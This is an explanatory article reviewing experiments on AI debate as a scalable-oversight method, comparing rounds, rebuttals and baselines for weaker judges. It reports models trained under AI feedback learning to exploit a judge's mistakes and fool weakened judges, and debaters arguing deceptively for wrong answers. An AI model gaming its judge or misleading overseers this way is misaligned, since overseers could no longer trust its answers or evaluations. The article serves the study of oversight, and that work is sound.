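In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the DeepMind team tested a wider range of questions, taking 128 from each of nine tasks that included reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images. Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. Whether the debaters wrote simultaneously or in turn also made little difference, although writing in turn lets one side attack a final argument that the other can no longer defend. This suggests that the unanswered rebuttals in the two-turn study were not a serious handicap, though the judges in these later tests were models.

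The models in both of these experiments were only prompted to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters instead. They rewarded Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, for statements that convinced a GPT-4-Turbo judge, which they had tuned on earlier verdicts from human judges. They trained one set of models for single-turn debates and another for two-turn debates. The judge, which could not see the story, was equally accurate with both.

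A transcript from Arnesen and colleagues shows how little a second turn can add. The question is why a family is travelling together through space. One debater argues that they are missionaries who want to colonise planets, and quotes a character's plan to have many babies. The other argues that they want to make money, and quotes the grandfather's remark about a hundred million dollars. In the second turn, each debater accuses the other of misinterpreting the character's words, in almost identical language. A judge who has not read the story cannot tell which accusation is fair. Arnesen and colleagues could not determine whether their debaters refuted badly or the judge failed to use good refutations.

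Both explanations predict that stronger models would benefit more from rebuttals. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate with much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with or without rebuttals 94 to 99 percent of the time.

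| Study | Could the judge see the source material? | Lengths compared | Result for model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | No | One to six rounds | Best after one or two |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | No in three tasks, yes in six | One and three rounds | No significant difference |
| Arnesen and colleagues | No | One and two turns | Equal accuracy |
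| Elasky and colleagues | Yes | With and without rebuttals | Almost identical verdicts |

In the last row, the critic had seen the proposed solution, so its first message already served as a counter-argument. That message accounted for the whole improvement over a model defending its solution unopposed, and further exchanges added nothing.

In 2022, however, the first informed criticism did not help either. Elasky and colleagues offer a possible reason. In their experiments, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings where debate failed, judges did less checking themselves after a critic had spoken. In one of them, the judge had verified 67–82 percent of its correct verdicts itself without a critic, but only 16–31 percent with one. Something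 similar could have happened to people in 2022 if reading the arguments left them with less time or inclination to search the story. The researchers tested only five pairings, so they treat their condition for when debate helps as a hypothesis.

### An extra turn that helped

One recent experiment did find an extra turn useful. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's verdicts replace human ratings. The main problem is that the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards keep rising while its answers get worse.

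In the debate version, a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided. The best accuracy during training was 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one, compared with 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct. The judge also stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model learned to fool it sooner, but adding another round of debate made up for this.

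The DeepMind researchers considered the lack of benefit from extra rounds in their 2024 study a mildly negative sign, but thought that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds to attack what an opponent had just said. Kenton and colleagues now provide some evidence that extra rounds can be useful during training, even if they rarely change the verdict on a finished debate.

This differs from the 2022 setting. The New York writers earned bonuses for persuading judges and saw some of their results between rounds, which is a mild form of training. But their judges were capable adults with the story in front of them. If an extra turn mainly helps a weak judge resist a model that is learning to fool it, there is little reason to expect that it would have helped those readers.

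The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that debate failed in 2022 simply because the arguments were too short. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's messages grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, about the length of the 2022 arguments, and debate worked. They acknowledge that this limit can stop a critic from explaining a point properly, but short statements can evidently help a judge, at least on problems where a critic can point to a specific wrong step.

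### One turn with the story hidden

If having too few turns was the main problem in 2022, a single-turn debate should also fail when the judge cannot see the story. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes almost exactly this test. Versions of Claude 2 served as debaters and judge, and the judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had struggled because the models did not engage with their opponents, so Radhakrishnan had each debater write one statement without seeing the other's, as the writers had done in the single-turn study.

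Before any training on the task, the judge answered 73.1 percent of 500 questions correctly after reading the debates, while a judge that saw only the question and answers got 67.2 percent right. After training, the figures were 77.7 and 67.0 percent. With 500 questions, the gap before training is barely larger than chance could easily produce, but the gap after training is clear.

One statement per side can therefore help a judge who has no other information. This fits the single-turn study, where the arguments also helped more than the story alone and failed only in comparison with the snippets. Radhakrishnan's experiment did not include a comparison with snippets.

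In one test, run only with models, Khan and colleagues let GPT-4-Turbo debaters use quotations only, arguments only, or both, with GPT-4-Turbo also judging. The judge did worst with arguments alone, because dishonest debaters could lie more easily. It did much better with quotations alone than with both. The researchers concluded that any use of ordinary language helped the side defending the wrong answer. They kept arguments in their main experiments because they make debates easier for people to read and closer to how people would use such a system.

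This is the same comparison as in 2022, and the result points in the same direction. Once the judge had quotations from both sides, the arguments did not help, even though the judge could not see the story and the debaters could reply to each other over several rounds. The quotations-only format may even be a stronger baseline than the snippets, since these debaters could choose new quotations in response to the other side's.

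Human judges might have made better use of the arguments than the models did. GPT-4-Turbo tended to favour longer statements, and model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations even when told not to. People judged the same debates more accurately than any of the models, whose best result was 76 percent. But most of the human judges who answered the survey said they relied mainly on quotations, so the arguments may not have helped them much either. Khan and colleagues did not run the quotations-only test with people.

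Experiments by Arnesen and colleagues help explain why a baseline with evidence from both sides is so hard to beat. They compared debate against a single consultant and against two stronger forms of consultancy, in which a separate consultant argues for each answer.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One consultant, assigned the right answer half the time | 68 |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72 |
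| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75 |
| A debate | 77 |

Debate had a nine-point advantage over a single consultant, and seven of those points came from letting the judge hear and compare the cases for both answers. The other two came with debate itself, but rebuttals may not explain even those. In the single-turn version, which has no rebuttals, models trained to debate still mostly led to more accurate verdicts than models trained as consultants. The trained debaters also quoted nearly twice as much of the story as they had at the start of training, while the consultants quoted less. Competing in front of the judge seems to have taught the debaters to present better evidence.

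Michael and colleagues had suggested that the threat of another round made the 2023 debaters more honest and informative. These results suggest that a rival statement on the same page can have some of that effect without another round. The 2022 snippet condition, with quotations from two competing writers, therefore already included much of what makes a debate better than a single consultant.

### Judges who already have the information

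Debate has been less successful when the judge can see everything the debaters can. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared debate with a judge who answers the question alone. On the three tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest. But all the judges, including the weakest, did better when they could read the article than when they saw a debate about it.

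Results were mixed on the five text tasks where nothing was hidden. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with debate, but it was judging debates between copies of itself, which gave it little new information. Gemma, a small model and the weakest judge, also did worse with debate. Debate beat consultancy on all these tasks, so a study that used only consultancy as a baseline would have found that debate helped on every task.

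Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested difficult expert questions, again without hiding anything, and focused on those that two expert models had answered differently. A weaker model judging an ordinary debate between the experts was right 49.2 percent of the time, about the same as picking one of their two answers at random. It was right 62.1 percent of the time when the experts instead worked together to find the exact point on which they disagreed, and either could adopt the other's answer.

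Jiang and colleagues argue that most positive findings about debate come from experiments that hide material from the judge, and that withholding information is a poor way to simulate a less able judge. But their own format assumes that the experts are generally trying to be truthful, and a model that wanted to mislead the judge would have no reason to concede. Their comparison therefore does not show how to handle the dishonest writers of the 2022 studies, who had to defend a wrong answer to the end.

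*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, on COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues, on little-known technologies, both found clear gains for human judges. Neither study hid a text from the judges, but both measured the gains against what people had believed beforehand. Both used three rounds and didn't vary the number. Only the first let judges ask questions during debates.

| | Before (%) | After (%) |
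|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Little-known technologies, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Little-known technologies, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |

The small net changes under consultancy combine large shifts in both directions. In the COVID-19 study, about three quarters of the people who began with the wrong answer ended with the right one when the consultant argued for it. Of those who began with the right answer and heard the consultant argue against it, only about half kept it. These effects nearly cancelled out because the consultant defended a false position about half the time. Debate avoids this problem by showing everyone both sides, which is an advantage over hearing one unreliable adviser. But neither study had a group that saw the sources alone, so the results don't show whether the arguments add anything to those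 sources.

In the study by Carro and colleagues, the model judge Claude Sonnet 4, given no instruction to hold a false belief, was right 85.3 percent of the time before the debate and 78.9 percent after it. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. So a judge who already knows most of the answers can still gain from a debate, but can lose more accuracy from a misleading one. The people in the study started at only 41.3 percent. In the two-turn study of 2022, judges with snippets were already right on more than 80 percent of the questions they answered, so their starting accuracy was closer to that of the models than to that of the people.

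### Whether two turns were too few

A shortage of turns now looks like a weak explanation for the 2022 results. In four groups of experiments, on stories, code, logic and other tasks, model judges did about as well after one statement per side as after several. The exception occurred while a model was learning to fool a deliberately weakened judge. If people resemble these judges at all, a third or fourth turn would probably not have made the 2022 results positive.

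The later experiments may not closely resemble debates between skilled people. The weaker models lost accuracy as debates grew longer, which suggests they were losing track of the argument, and the debaters often didn't address each other's points. A patient person reading a debate between skilled people could get more out of a good reply. The two-turn study remains the only published test that isolates the effect of a rebuttal on human judges reading these stories, and it was too small to rule out a gain of a few points. Christiano also expected that such debates might have to become quite complicated, and none of the later experiments tested debates that were nearly as complicated as he had in mind.

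The results depend more on the baseline than on the number of rounds. Debate did well compared with judges who had only the question, people's earlier beliefs, and a single adviser who was wrong half the time. Its results were poor or mixed compared with judges who had the source or quotations from both sides. This pattern holds for both one-round and three-round debates.

Hiding the text matters too, mostly because it lowers the judge's baseline accuracy. A judge who cannot search the story depends on the debaters for every fact, so almost any honest evidence helps. But the quotations-only test by Khan and colleagues suggests that hiding the story would not have been enough to reverse the 2022 finding, because their model judge had no access to the text and still did better without the arguments. Extending that result to human judges is an inference, and it is the weakest part of this explanation.
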